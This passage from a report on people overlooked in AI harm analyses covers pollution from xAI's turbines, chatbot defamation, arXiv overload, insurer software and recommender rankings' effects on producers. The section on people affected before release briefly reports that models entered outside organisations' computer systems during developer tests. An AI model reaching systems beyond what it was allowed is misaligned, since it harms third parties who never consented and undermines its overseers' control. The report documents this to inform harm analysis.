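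About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Qiang and colleagues estimate from air quality models that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, over 80% of them outside Mississippi. The figure rises to about 8.5 with a more recent estimate of how deadly fine particles are. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the effects of ozone.

Qiang and colleagues also show that the case for reducing pollution can depend on whose harm is counted. Most of the turbines lack selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Fitted to new turbines and used for 30 years, it would prevent damage worth roughly one and a half times its cost if the calculation includes every state, but less than its cost if it includes only Mississippi. The treatment also costs more than it saves if the calculation covers only a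 single temporary stay, even though the same turbine can go on to pollute somewhere else. An analyst in Mississippi could therefore calculate correctly and still reject the treatment, because most of the people it would protect live in other states.

These residents had few ways to object. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. A permit for a large power plant normally involves a public comment period, so the exemption removed the neighbours' usual chance to comment. Residents of Tennessee also can't vote for Mississippi's officials.

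The courts were the remaining option, and the NAACP, a national civil-rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, while Qiang and colleagues put the fleet's capacity that month at about twice as much. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused, and at the end of October it also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The judge held that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", but she has not yet decided whether the company must pay penalties or install controls. Akers reported in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* that neighbours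 of an xAI data centre in Memphis have separately filed a class action.

### How marginalisation compounds the harm

The people in the hotspot differ demographically from the region as a whole. About 76% are Black and 27% live below the federal poverty line, as the table shows.

| Area | Black residents | Below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
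| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

On the Tennessee side of the hotspot, 93% of residents are Black. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) also found that pollution was worst in Black neighbourhoods.

Poverty makes the same pollution harder to escape. A wealthy household could move away, or pay for its own air monitor and a lawyer. Logsdon's account suggests that a family on a landscaper's wage could not come close to affording these options. The figures are good evidence that the burden is unequal, but they don't show why the company chose the site, or that officials would have treated richer or whiter neighbours better.

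The entry "residents near the power plant" is therefore too coarse for a harm analysis. It would have hidden the difference in income and the state line, which largely determine who can do something about the smoke.

### People whom a chatbot describes falsely

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a summary in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him. The judge noted that ChatGPT warns users it can get facts wrong and that the journalist had quickly worked out that the answer was false.

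This was reasonable on the facts, because the journalist published nothing and Walters lost little. But the warnings are addressed to users. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may ignore the warnings and believe the answer, and the applicant could then be rejected without knowing why.

She would have trouble complaining because the conversation is private. Even if she heard about it, she might get a different answer when she typed in her own name. This could be one reason why reputational harm, in the incidents that Li and colleagues coded, tended to fall on the people and organisations that use or build a system. A lawyer who cites invented precedents finds out in court, while someone whom a chatbot has slandered may never find out at all. (The subjects of sexual deepfakes are also victims of output about them, but there the user usually intends the harm.)

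### Volunteers who have to read the output

AI reduces the work of writing text more than the work of checking it. arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

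Some of the growth is real research that AI has sped up, and arXiv allows authors to use AI. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' unpaid time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result, so careful authors lose time too.

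Li and colleagues added a new category for this kind of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", because they did not find it in earlier lists. The harm is easy to miss because a single text, such as one mediocre paper, may be harmless in itself, and a test of the writing tool would show that the author was satisfied.

Moderators usually can't tell which tool produced a paper, so they have no developer to complain to. arXiv could only restrict submitters, so on 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap, and it also holds back careful researchers who have three good papers to submit.

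Most recipients have less power than arXiv. A teacher can't cap the number of essays her class hands in, and if she tries to guess which ones AI wrote, she may accuse an honest student. Li and colleagues found seven cases where it was unclear whether someone had used generative AI, some of which led to false accusations of dishonesty.

### Patients and their families

Software can also harm people by influencing those who have power over them. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the families of two patients who had died alleged that the insurer relied on these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors had recommended. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025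 a federal judge dismissed much of the suit but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

Patients can formally appeal a refusal. According to the complaint, insurers lose over 90% of these appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients make one. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%. Still, a sick 90-year-old is badly placed to fight an insurer, so the low number of appeals is poor evidence of how many patients have a grievance.

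The choice of metric may have made things worse. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted patients' stays to come within 1% of the predicted length. A stay that ended on the predicted day would have met that target even if the patient could not walk.

Gene Lokken, one of the two patients, was a decision subject because the software made a prediction about him. His family paid for his care once the insurer stopped, but they were not decision subjects. An analysis that includes every decision subject can therefore still miss the relatives who pay the bills or take over the nursing. Tenants are in a similar position to patients when a landlord relies on a screening score, and so are their children, who have to move too. People whose work is ranked by recommender systems depend on those systems in a similar way.

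### People affected before release

A stakeholder list that begins with a product's launch omits people who are affected before the system has any users. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody had considered those organisations, or the staff and customers who relied on the systems or had data in them. They had not agreed to take part and might not have known about the test, so they often depended on the developer to tell them.

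### How much power do these people have?

Ajmani and colleagues asked twelve secondary stakeholders this question: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They judge participation in AI by three conditions, which they picture as rungs of a ladder. A person is *informed* if she knows enough to decide whether to take part. She *consents* if she can agree or refuse without coercion. She has *agency* if she can also shape the outcome of her participation. In their view, each rung requires the ones below it.

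Knowing about the problem gave the interviewees little power over it. Sabrina is a volunteer moderator on a platform whose posts developers use to train language models. As a researcher, she understood this, but her only choices were to leave the community or let developers use her work. Leaving would mean giving up something she values, and it presumably wouldn't remove what she had already written. She said her fellow moderators mostly weren't thinking about the issue.

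Some of the others gained influence by becoming activists. Katie now campaigns for data workers' rights, and Fiona set up a support group for former moderators. Both spoke well of the research conferences that had invited them to tell their stories. But Katie said the work takes a lot of time and energy, and Ajmani and colleagues worry that it falls on people who are already heavily burdened.

The researchers and developers could treat people fairly when they met them. Sean, who builds AI tools for farmers, asked them what they needed and revised his model after they had tried it. That approach doesn't work for a dataset collected from millions of strangers. Maddie, who trains models on public data, writes online articles to inform the people it came from, but she admits this can feel hollow because she can't know whether those people read the articles.

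Maddie and Sabrina disagree about how hard the problem is. Maddie thinks she can't get everyone's consent unless platforms let each user opt in or out. Sabrina thinks platforms already know how to offer this but don't because no law requires it. On either view, the decision lies with the platforms, so a research team can't fix the problem alone.

Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, which probably drew people who were better informed and more critical than most. The study is therefore weak evidence that data contributors in general are unhappy, but better evidence that they lack power, because people who know less than Sabrina are unlikely to have more options.

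The ladder is also a better fit for people who help build AI than for people who live with its effects. Neither the writers in *Bartz* nor the neighbours in Southaven consented to anything, but both groups gained some power through the courts, which required a law that covered their injury and somebody able to pay for the case.

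## How do recommender systems affect the people whose work they recommend?

A recommender system chooses which songs, videos, articles or products to show each person. The people and organisations that make or supply those items are its *producers*, and their audience and income often depend on where the system ranks them. Search engines rank items similarly, but in response to a query, and can harm producers in the same ways.

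Most producers want to take part in the system, unlike the authors in *Bartz* or the neighbours in Southaven. A musician uploads a song in the hope that a streaming service will recommend it. A harm analysis can easily overlook her because she looks like a willing business partner. But she has little say over the ranking and usually can't see how it works.

### From a prediction to a ranked list

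Suppose a listener opens a music app. The system first narrows a catalogue of millions of tracks to a few hundred candidates, such as songs that people with similar listening histories have played. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely she is to play the song, finish it or save it, and the system combines those predictions into a score. It then sorts the candidates by score, applies a few rules (perhaps no more than two songs by one artist) and shows her the top ten or twenty. Finally, it records what she does and uses those records as training data for later predictions.

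The predictions are all about the listener, and the score doesn't depend on what the musician earns or whether she can afford to make another record.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) observe in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that research on recommender systems has almost exclusively evaluated the experience of the person receiving the recommendations. One reason is that the usual datasets contain little or no information about anyone else, so researchers can't work out how much each producer earned. Labels such as "Recommended for you" also encourage people to think of the viewer as the only person the system serves. Music services have a commercial reason to focus on listeners too, because an unhappy listener can cancel her subscription, while losing one unhappy musician barely changes the catalogue.

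In practice, companies also consider other interests, including their own. Burke and colleagues call this standard, but say platforms are often reluctant to discuss it. At the bottom of a Spotify help page, they found a rare admission that "commercial considerations, such as the cost of content" may influence recommendations.

### Everyone with a stake in a song

Burke and colleagues divide the stakeholders of a recommender system into six types. Their word for producers is "providers".

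| Type | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People who receive the recommendations | Listeners |
| Producers | Those who create or stand behind the items | A record label |
| Upstream | People whom the system affects through a producer | Songwriters and artists |
| Downstream | People whom the consumers' choices affect | A concert venue |
| System | The organisation that runs the recommender | The streaming service |
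| Third-party | Others who have an interest in the system without dealing with it directly | An agency that enforces anti-discrimination law in job recommendations |

All but the last example come from a hypothetical music streaming service. The artist's place in it is debatable. In their table of goals, Burke and colleagues put her upstream with the songwriter, because the label supplies the recording, but they also describe her performance as the item the system recommends. A musician who uploads her own songs would clearly be a producer. As with direct and indirect stakeholders, a company that promises to consult "producers" could leave out most musicians if it counts only the labels it has contracts with.

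When a music service recommends a song, the songwriter receives royalties, the artist gains recognition, and the label earns revenue and learns what to release next. The service earns money and keeps its subscribers. A concert venue may use the song's popularity to plan its schedule, then sell tickets and merchandise to people who discovered the artist through the app.

Suppose the service updates its model and the song drops from tenth place to thirtieth. The listener hears a different song that she likes almost as much, and the service keeps her subscription. But the songwriter, artist and label can't easily replace their audience, so they could lose most of the song's income, and the venue may have booked an artist whom fewer people now know. A test of listener satisfaction would show almost no change, because listeners can easily replace one song with another.

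These interests can also conflict more directly. Burke and colleagues give the example of a service that earns more by favouring popular artists, which makes it harder for less popular ones to build an audience.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose the listener's screen has room for ten songs. The model predicts a 30.0% chance that she will play the tenth song and a 29.9% chance for the eleventh. The tenth song appears on her screen and the eleventh does not, although she would probably have liked them equally. If the same thing happens for a million listeners, one musician reaches a large audience and the other reaches almost nobody. (Researchers call the attention an item can expect from its positions its *exposure*, and have several formulas for it.)

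The gap then tends to grow. Listeners mostly play what they see, so the tenth song collects plays while the eleventh doesn't. When the company retrains the model, the new data contains evidence that people like the tenth song but none about the eleventh. New musicians start out like the eleventh song, because the model has no plays of their work to learn from.

A 2006 experiment shows how strong this feedback can be. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

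Downloads were more unequal in the worlds where people could see download counts, and more unequal still when the researchers sorted the songs by popularity. Success also became harder to predict. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck made a great difference to the songs in between.

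The experiment supports the mechanism, but it can't show how large the effect is on a modern streaming service. Everyone in a world saw the same counts, whereas a recommender can find the few thousand people who would enjoy an obscure song. That could make audience sizes less unequal. But a recommender that learns from its own past rankings could preserve an artist's early disadvantage for years, including one caused by prejudice or a small marketing budget.

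### Turkish news sites and a ranking change

Producers who have built an audience can lose it quickly. In autumn 2024, far fewer readers reached independent Turkish news sites through Google News and Discover, a feed that recommends articles to people on their phones. On 15 November the journalist Bahadır Özgür said that changes to Google's algorithms had cut the sites' traffic by 60–80% and that revenue would fall by a similar amount, according to Duvar English's *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash*. The web coordinator of the newspaper BirGün said that traffic from the two services had nearly vanished.

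The fall lasted about a month, and a second one began at the end of January 2025. In March, nine outlets said in a joint statement that many sites had lost 98% of their referrals from Discover and News, according to Bianet's summary, *Turkey's independent media protest Google over 'algorithmic censorship'*. This is consistent with Özgür's lower figure, because sites also get readers in other ways.

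Gazete Duvar, one of the best-known independent outlets, announced its closure the day before the statement. Its owner, Vedat Zencir, mainly blamed the changes and said he could no longer make projections, Bianet reported in *Independent news outlet Gazete Duvar shutting down due to financial difficulties*. Hayatsever and Erkoyun (2025) report in *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes* that the outlet also blamed inflation.

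The traffic figures come from the outlets and from journalists who sympathised with them, and one source, Duvar English, was Gazete Duvar's English edition. But *Turkey* (2026), an overview by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, also links a series of algorithm updates, particularly Google's, to traffic losses of up to 80%. Because so many sites reported that traffic from the same two Google services collapsed at the same time, a change at Google is by far the most likely cause. It is less clear that Gazete Duvar would have survived without that change.

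Whether Google meant to hurt these outlets is a separate question. A spokesperson told Hayatsever and Erkoyun that the changes did not target individual websites and that Google would never promote or disadvantage a viewpoint. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action* reported that the update was aimed mainly at sites that attract clicks with tricks such as popular keywords. Pro-government media have also complained. In August 2026, Haber's *Google'dan algoritma tuzağı* (2026) accused Google of restricting Turkish publishers of original work in favour of sites that copy it. That complaint concerned a later update, but it makes a deliberate campaign against the opposition somewhat less likely.

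Even a politically neutral change to Google's rankings could hurt independent outlets more than others. The Turkish government influences around 90% of the country's media, and private companies are reluctant to advertise on independent sites, so these sites depend heavily on revenue from Google. They must also meet traffic targets to qualify for public advertising, so a fall in the rankings can cost them that income as well. A pro-government site with the same fall has other advertisers. Analysts who listed only "news publishers" as stakeholders would miss this difference.

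Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with company filings and found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not disclosed this type of risk to investors before or after the Turkish case. Across their sample, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a lost readership in Turkey probably costs Alphabet very little.

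A ranking change made for a good purpose can also cause sudden losses. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) collected complaints from businesses that depend on Google. Several were about a policy that Google tightened in November 2024 to stop firms from placing content on a well-regarded website just to rank higher. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), a coupon provider said that the policy had cost it more than 80% of its UK turnover, while stand-alone coupon sites were unaffected. Google may well have been right to stop the practice, but a firm that had built its business around the old ranking still lost revenue.

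### Demotion without an explanation

A platform can lower an item's rank without removing it, often without telling the creator. Creators on social media call this "shadow banning". A creator who suspects a demotion usually has no way to check, because an item can also lose viewers when people tire of it.

Specialist retailers of sexual wellness products told the CMA about a similar problem. They said that SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, restricted their pages but not those of general retailers such as Amazon and Boots that sell the same or similar products. They reported that their website traffic and sales had fallen substantially, by up to 20%, since October 2021. A few had tried to raise the matter with Google through several channels and received no meaningful response.

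Platforms have also demoted marginalised people in an attempt to protect them. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had told moderators to limit the reach of users they considered vulnerable to bullying, including people with disabilities. Some of these users' videos stopped appearing in the main recommendation feed after reaching between 6,000 and 10,000 views. TikTok said the policy had been temporary and admitted the approach was wrong.

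Someone at TikTok had evidently thought about disabled users, but as potential victims of other users' comments rather than as creators who wanted an audience. The policy meant to protect them took away part of that audience. Asking a few disabled creators might have revealed the problem before the policy took effect.

Uncertainty about the ranking can do harm even when no one has been unfairly demoted. One publisher told the CMA that it negotiated cautiously with Google because it did not know what might affect its position in search results. Other publishers suspected that Google had promoted the discussion site Reddit after the two companies signed a data deal in February 2024. After an update that August, Reddit rose from the 78th most visible site in US search results to the third.

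An innocent explanation is also plausible, because Google began favouring user-generated content in November 2023, before the deal. The CMA found no direct evidence that Google's individual ranking decisions were unfair, but it had not audited the algorithms. Publishers can't audit them either, so they must make business decisions without knowing which explanation is right.

### Working for the ranking

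Producers who can't see the ranking rules still have to guess what they are. A specialised search provider told the CMA that its staff could need 500 to 1,000 hours or more to understand and respond to a complex change to Google's algorithms. A thousand hours is about six months' work for one full-time employee. A publisher spends roughly £100,000 a year on outside tools to help it understand the ranking, and employs a significant number of people to react to changes.

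None of that money improves what readers see. The costs also favour large producers, since a musician who records in her bedroom can't hire a team to study the recommender. The systems also keep changing. Google made over 4,500 changes to its search engine in 2023, although most were presumably minor.

The pressure can change the work. An editor who needs readers from Discover has a reason to choose stories and headlines that do well there, regardless of what she thinks her readers need to know. If Hürriyet Daily News is right that the Turkish sites filled their pages with popular keywords, they were responding to what the ranking rewarded at the time. Google then changed the ranking and penalized them for it.

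The firms that supplied these figures wanted the regulator to act, so they had some reason to give high estimates. The figures also measure only the cost of keeping up. Nobody can easily count the songs and articles that producers decided not to make because the ranking would have buried them.

### Competition from machine-made songs

Musicians now compete with AI-generated songs for places in the ranking. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of the music it receives. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

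The fraud can hurt musicians because streaming services typically pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to plays. Someone can upload thousands of generated songs, have bots play them, and collect money that would otherwise go to musicians with real listeners. Deezer excludes the manipulated streams it detects from royalty payments. If the 2025 rate of fraud still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated music make up less than half a percent of streams on Deezer, so musicians there have probably lost little money directly so far.

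Deezer leaves tracks that it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. Listeners on other services do seem to come across such music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from another service in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. Because a single track was enough to be counted, this figure is weak evidence of how much money musicians have lost.

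Forecasts of the damage are much larger. A study for CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. CISAC represents the creators who would lose that revenue, and Deezer, which took part in the study, sells its detection software to other companies. These interests don't make the forecast wrong, but the current share of streams gives it little support.

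The remedy also creates new decision subjects. If Deezer's software mistakes a human musician's song for a generated one, the song disappears from recommendations. On a peak day the service receives tens of thousands of human-made tracks, so even an error rate of one in a thousand would wrongly exclude dozens of them. A harm analysis of the detector should include those musicians, and they should have a way to appeal.

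### When the search engine answers the question

News publishers compete with Google's AI Overviews, which summarise their articles above the links to them. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) cites 2025 research by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. When a summary appeared, 8% of users clicked an ordinary search result, compared with 15% without one. Only 1% clicked a source in the summary.

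The summaries probably did not cause the whole difference. Google may be more likely to show one when a question has a short answer, and people asking such questions might have clicked less anyway. But publishers' fear that summaries reduce clicks is plausible, since someone who has read the answer has less reason to visit the site. If the click rate fell from 15% to 8% on every query, a site would lose nearly half of its search visitors.

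The user gets an answer sooner, but this harms the publisher that paid a reporter to find it. It eventually harms users too if fewer publishers can afford reporters.

Publishers had little bargaining power because they needed to appear in search results. Gazete Vatan's *Medya devlerinden Google'a büyük rest! Yapay zekâya karşı içerikleri kapatma seçeneği masada* (2026) reported in July that Politico, USA Today and The Economist were nevertheless considering closing their content to Google.

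Regulators have started to give publishers more control over how Google uses their work. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and refuse its use for fine-tuning, a later stage of training AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links. It has nine months to make all the changes. Publishers that opt out keep their place in the ordinary results, and Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 the European Union opened an antitrust investigation into the same features and the use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026).

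Opting out may not bring the readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write a summary from its competitors' articles, and the newspaper loses even the 1% who click on sources. Opting out helps publishers much more if many of them do it together, or use the threat of it to negotiate payment. Publishers may also have to make one broad choice across several AI features, according to criticism reported in *The Tiger Awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe.

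### The case for putting users first

Platforms have good reasons to rank by what users want. People open a music app to hear songs they like, and if the service ranked musicians by need, many listeners would leave and the musicians would lose that audience too. This argument is strong when one song suits the listener much better than another, but if the tenth and eleventh songs have nearly equal scores, the service could alternate between them with almost no loss to the listener.

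Secrecy about the algorithm can also help prevent cheating. Burke and colleagues cite the long history of search engine spam as evidence that some producers will misrepresent their items if they know what the algorithm favours. Honest producers would then lose places to dishonest ones. Burke and colleagues say it is still an open research question how to tell producers about their results without helping them cheat.

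Many producers also get their audience from the ranking. A musician without a label can now reach listeners in countries where no shop would have stocked her record. The Turkish sites could lose most of their traffic from a change at Google only because Google had been sending it to them. But producers rely on that traffic when they hire staff and sign leases, which is a reason to warn them before taking it away, even if they have no right to keep it.

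The UK's new rules try to balance these interests. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It also covers Discover and AI features. Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can prepare for, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Google had argued that long delays would expose users to more spam and malware. The CMA also accepted that Google does not have to publish information that would help people manipulate the results.

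Publishers gain limited ways to complain. They can ask Google to reconsider a penalty its staff imposed by hand, and they can report a change that may have harmed a whole market. The second process does not cover a publisher's complaint that it has merely fallen behind a competitor. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's summary for publishers, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). After that, it must report a change to the regulator if 50 different publishers give feedback on it within 30 business days. Only nine outlets signed the Turkish statement, so a similar group of small British publishers would need 41 more to trigger a report.

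## How can harm to producers be measured?

A platform can measure harm to producers only if it records what happens to them, but the usual research datasets leave out who made each item and what they earned. A typical dataset is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell contains a rating, or a 1 if the user clicked or played the item, and is otherwise empty. If a musician's song has many empty cells, a researcher can't tell from the table whether users ignored the song or the system never showed it to them.

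The usual scores for recommender systems can miss harm to producers. Researchers hide some of each user's clicks, have the system produce a ranked list, and give it a higher score the closer the hidden items are to the top of the list. If the hidden items are two songs the listener played, the score is the same whichever song ranks first, so a system can always favour one of two equally good musicians without lowering its score.

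Live tests can miss effects on producers too. Companies usually divide their users at random, give one group a new version of the recommender, and compare the groups. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, point out that both groups still see the same creators. If the new version encourages a creator to post more, users of the old version see her extra videos as well, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect on her. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the creators too, and show each group of users only videos by the creators assigned to it.

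### Exposure and merit

Most research on fairness to producers measures their exposure. A common formula gives the item in position k of a list the weight

v(k) = 1 / log₂(1 + k)

The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. An item that isn't on the list gets nothing. *TFROM* (2021) defines a producer's total exposure as the sum of these weights over all its items and all users:

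exposure of p = Σ (over users u) Σ (over p's items i) v(position of i in u's list)

Some producers' items suit users better than others', so researchers often divide exposure by merit. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, call a ranking fair in this sense if the ratio is the same for each group of items:

exposure of A / merit of A = exposure of B / merit of B

Merit here usually means relevance, the estimated chance that a user will want the item.

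The weights are a convention. *TFROM* cites research finding that users largely ignore even the fifth item, but the formula gives that position 39% of the weight of the first. A platform can estimate better weights by moving items around and recording what users look at. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) deals with lists in which neighbouring items also affect how much attention an item gets, so position alone is a poor guide.

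Exposure is what Metcalf and colleagues would call an impact, a stand-in for harms such as lost income.

### Two producers and 1,000 users

Suppose a platform shows 1,000 users the same two items. Producer A's item has a relevance of 0.81 and producer B's has 0.80. A's item always comes first. If first position has an exposure weight of 1 and second position has a weight of 0.631, A's total exposure is 1,000 and B's is about 631. Exposure per unit of relevance is about 1,235 for A and 789 for B. A's item is about 1% more relevant but gets 58% more exposure.

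Now suppose the platform swaps the order for half the users. Each producer's exposure becomes 500 × 1 + 500 × 0.631, or about 815. B's exposure rises 29% and A's falls 18%.

To find the cost to users, multiply each item's relevance by the weight of its position and add the results:

- A first: 0.81 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.631 = 1.3147
- B first: 0.80 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.631 = 1.3111

The average of the two is 1.3129, about 0.14% less than if A always came first.

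Singh and Joachims apply the same idea to six job applicants, three men and three women, whose relevance to employers ranges from 0.76 to 0.81. The men have the three highest scores. If the system sorts by relevance, the women get about 45% less exposure on average than the men, according to the formula. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30% in a nearly identical example, but their formula doesn't produce that figure.) Giving both groups equal average exposure makes the list about 0.4% less useful to employers.

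### Why the cost to users can be larger

In both examples, users lose little relevance because the items are almost equally relevant. If B's relevance were 0.10 instead of 0.80, swapping the order for half the users would reduce their position-weighted relevance by 15%. Equal exposure does not depend on relevance, so it requires the same swap in either case.

The loss to users from treating producers fairly also depends on how much users' tastes differ. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) models two groups of users with opposite preferences. If half of them love folk and the other half love metal, the system can give everyone their favourite and both producers get an audience, so users lose nothing. If nearly everyone prefers folk, each extra metal recommendation mostly goes to someone who would rather have had folk. Greenwood and colleagues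 prove that, in this model, the worst-served user loses more as one group comes to outnumber the other.

A system that has to find an audience for unpopular items may send them to new users, because it has no record of what those users dislike. In theory, new users can end up with the items that everyone else likes least.

Greenwood and colleagues tested this with a prototype that recommends arXiv papers. The fairness rule did reduce recommendation quality less for more varied groups of readers. Readers about whom the system knew little got poor recommendations, but the rule did not make those recommendations worse on average. Without the rule, and with as many readers as papers, over 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader.

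### From a producer's values to a number

Exposure is convenient, but producers may care more about something else. Burke and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out what to measure:

1. Identify the stakeholders. Platform staff know where the items come from, and producers can name people further upstream, such as songwriters.
2. Ask each group what it values, through interviews, surveys or workshops, until new participants stop raising new points.
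3. Turn those values into goals for this particular system.
4. Choose a measure for each goal, and ask the people concerned whether it captures what they meant.
5. Decide whether to combine the measures into one score.

Later steps can send the team back to earlier ones, for instance when an interview reveals a group that nobody had listed.

Burke and colleagues give the example of a musician who values community and wants to build an audience. They define her audience as everyone who plays her songs more than a set number of times a month. To calculate her score, they count the people outside that audience who heard one of her songs to the end after the system recommended it, and divide by the size of the audience. A musician with an audience of 200 and 50 of these new listeners scores 0.25. If the system recommended her only to her existing audience, her exposure could be high, but this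 score would be zero.

The measure is flawed because it cannot score musicians with no regular listeners, who most need an audience. For them, the formula divides by zero. Burke and colleagues present the measure as speculative. Their procedure came out of a 2024 research seminar and their examples are hypothetical, so the proposal, though sensible, still needs a trial on a real platform.

A team can combine the measures in a weighted sum, or set a minimum for some of them and choose the version that does best on the rest. It can also keep the measures separate, discard any version that another beats on at least one measure and matches or beats on all the others, and let people choose from those that remain. For a harm analysis, minimums or separate scores are safer than a weighted sum, because in a sum a tiny gain for each of a million listeners can cancel out the loss of one musician's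 whole audience.

### What averages hide

Average exposure is a particularly bad measure of harm because changing the order of producers cannot alter it. The platform has a fixed number of places to fill, so in the two-producer example the average is 815 whether A always comes first or the two take turns.

Averages within groups have a similar problem. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that a ranking can treat two groups equally while exposure still drops steeply from one member of a group to the next. If nine of a hundred news sites lose most of their readers to the other ninety-one, the average for "news publishers" stays the same. A better report would give the number of producers who lost more than, say, half their exposure, and show small, new and marginalised producers separately.

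### What happened when platforms changed producers' exposure

Chen and colleagues tested a new way of choosing viewers for new videos on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users and 10 million creators. For each new video, the system picked 200 people who seemed likely to like it or comment on it, rather than to watch for a long time. Creators can see likes and comments but not viewing times. These picks took up 2% of all exposures. The first version increased the number of new videos shown at least 1,000 times by 11.7%, compared with a system that already favoured neglected videos. After 21 days of the final version, 2.9% more creators were posting on a given day.

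Chen and colleagues report that users' viewing time and daily visits did not fall, but they don't publish those figures, and most of the researchers work for the company that runs Kwai. They also report totals, which could hide that some creators posted less because their videos lost places to newcomers.

On Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, the producers are employers. Workers save jobs they like and get a notification when the employer posts a shift. The old recommender showed workers the jobs they were most likely to save, including many that rarely had shifts. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) tests a new system that moves exposure towards employers with unfilled shifts. The researchers randomly chose one of two neighbouring prefectures to receive the new system for a month, while the other kept the old one.

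The new system led to about 9 more matches a day between workers and shifts, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 18. This didn't seem to leave workers worse off. They were slightly more likely to save any given recommendation, probably because the lists contained fewer repeats. The share of shifts filled did not change, but it was already about 85%.

With only two prefectures, a local event such as heavy snow could account for some of the difference. The exposure results also need care. Among jobs that the system recommended at least once, the share recommended three times or fewer fell by about six percentage points, but this count leaves out any job that the system stopped recommending altogether. In Sekiya and colleagues' simulation, employers who rarely posted shifts went from about 19 recommendations per round to about 3. They probably lost little because they had little work to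 offer, but a count of this kind would also miss producers who lost a great deal.

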